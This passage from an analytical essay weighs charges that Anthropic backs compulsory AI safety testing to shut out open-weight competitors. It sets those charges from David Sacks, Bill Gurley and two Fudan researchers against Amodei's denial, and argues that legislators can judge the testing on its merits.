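The June order cost Anthropic sales, but critics had long accused the company of seeking regulation for commercial reasons. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means persuading the government to adopt strict rules that Anthropic can easily meet but new companies and open-model developers can't. In July 2026, Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) quotes an article by the investor Bill Gurley, who thought nearly everyone in the AI economy had reason to prefer open models except Anthropic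 and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed".

In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai give a more detailed version. They argue that a law requiring extensive safety testing would add little to Anthropic's costs, because the company already pays for such testing, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-model developers. Anthropic's reputation for safety could also attract investors if the company sells shares to the public. Yao and Guo think safety and commercial interest can reinforce each other, and they don't conclude that the company's safety claims are false.

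In his July statement for Anthropic, where he denied seeking a ban on open-weight models, Amodei said that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". This answers Sacks's charge more directly than it answers Yao and Guo's, which concerns compulsory testing. His proposed exemption for weaker models would spare most small developers, but not one that built a highly capable open-weight model, which is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

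Outsiders can't settle the question of motive. PPC Land repeats an anonymous source's claim that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim is compatible with Amodei's denial. Even Sacks has allowed that Anthropic's reasons may be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If Gurley is right that almost everyone else in the AI economy benefits from open models, they too have a commercial motive, which is to play down the risks of those models.

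A company's motive matters when people have to take its word, so Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique deserve less trust than tests by an institute with nothing to sell, such as AISI.

Compulsory testing could entrench Anthropic and could also prevent a catastrophe, whether Amodei cares about safety or revenue. Legislators can judge it by what the tests cost, which developers have to pay for them, and whether the results predict real harm. They don't need to trust Anthropic to accept that nobody can recall published weights, since Mistral advertises the same fact to its customers.
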